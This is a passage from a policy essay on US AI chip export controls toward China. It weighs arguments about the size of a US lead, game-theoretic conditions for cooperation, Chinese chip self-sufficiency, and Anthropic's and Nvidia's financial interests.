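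Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a small lead would be decisive. In their example, a one-level lead in AI might not be enough for a country to dominate its rival, and it might need a lead of 15 levels. The rival could also steal the leader's model. On the five-level scale of computer security they use, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only level five can stop the most capable governments. The controls would still be useful after a theft, because the thief needs chips to run the model.

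Amodei agrees with these two opponents of racing that restraint matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that discovering a danger is of little use if the developer can't stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model that looks dangerous. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also supports laws to protect civil liberties from AI in democracies. The case for a longer lead is much stronger if the United States adopts such rules than if its companies use the time to build faster.

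### Whether Beijing would agree to limits

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for cooperation by changing the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma one at a time. In each version, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0.

| Change to the payoffs | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | Best choice if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 2 | Race |
| Racing could cause a catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | Race |
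| The winner might not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | Either |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | Hold back |

They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters. But if we take the numbers literally, we can calculate how much each country would need to trust the other. In the last row, if *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above one-third. If racing alone were still worth 4, *p* would have to be above one-half. People who expect China to break an agreement, or who think winning would bring lasting dominance, therefore have more reason to keep the controls.

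Triolo would try to build that trust by loosening some controls, such as those on chips used to run models, as part of talks between the two governments about AGI. He would also revive the international safety meetings that Britain began in 2023, with Britain as a mediator.

Amodei would keep withholding chips while seeking an agreement. Beijing dismissed his September plan as a Cold War script, according to Stan. This suggests Chinese officials won't consider the slowdown he proposes separately from the embargo, though a government may reject a plan in public and still negotiate in private. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington has to be careful about tightening the controls, because China can restrict rare earths and American data centres use many Chinese components.

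Supporters of an international halt could favour or oppose the controls. Some opponents of the controls argue that any halt would have to set the same limit for both countries. The United States would then have to let China catch up or give up some of its own capability, and a longer US lead would make either harder to accept. But the controls would also leave fewer chips in China for inspectors to find. Supporters of a halt who think governments will agree only after a frightening accident have reason to keep chips scarce until then, while those who think governments could agree now have more reason to offer China relief.

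### Whether China would have made its own chips anyway

In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE, Amodei says China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and expects the critical period for AI to fall within those years. If he is right, the controls could be worthwhile even if they speed up Chinese chipmaking, because the extra chips would arrive after the critical period.

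Triolo thinks the controls have already helped Chinese technology. In The Cairo Review, he says that Eric Schmidt "basically admits" they accelerated China's progress in AI. That would be a reversal for Schmidt, who backed tighter controls in 2021, but Triolo only paraphrases him.

Phenomenal World reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, persuaded Trump to drop a ban on chip sales to China by arguing that it was better for China to depend on American designs than to have no American chips. Beijing's reluctance to import Nvidia's H200s makes that dependence doubtful. If China was always going to replace Nvidia, the United States loses little influence by imposing the controls.

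Supporters of the present controls can point out that Beijing set a goal of building its own chip industry in 2014, long before they began. But a government with that goal can still buy foreign chips for decades. Four years of restrictions may have convinced Chinese leaders that they can't rely on American suppliers, and selling H200s to China now wouldn't quickly change their minds.

### What Anthropic and Nvidia stand to gain

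Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic attributes the democracies' lead in computing power partly to the controls.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is preparing to go public and is already winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown would reduce Anthropic's growth somewhat, though it could also help the company stay ahead. Nvidia has the opposite interest in the controls because it earns money from every chip it sells to China.

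Triolo also looks at who funds the supporters. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder focused partly on AI risk, has been a major donor to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose former staff helped shape Biden's controls. He notes that one of Open Philanthropy's founders was an early backer of Anthropic. These links help explain how support for the controls spread through Washington, but they don't show that the controls are a mistake.

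A financial interest is a reason to be cautious about claims that outsiders can't check. Only Anthropic knows exactly what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train, for example, so readers have to rely on Amodei's word for the figure. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 are easier to trust where Irregular, which doesn't sell a competing model, found the same weakness.

A financial interest in a conclusion doesn't make someone's argument for it invalid. Amodei's claim that a temporary lead could last depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and Huang's claim depends on whether Chinese companies would keep buying Nvidia's chips if they could.

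Commercial interests can also affect which policies get attention. Neither Anthropic nor Nvidia would profit from a strict limit on computing power in both the United States and China, so supporters of a worldwide halt can't expect much help from either company in arguing for it.
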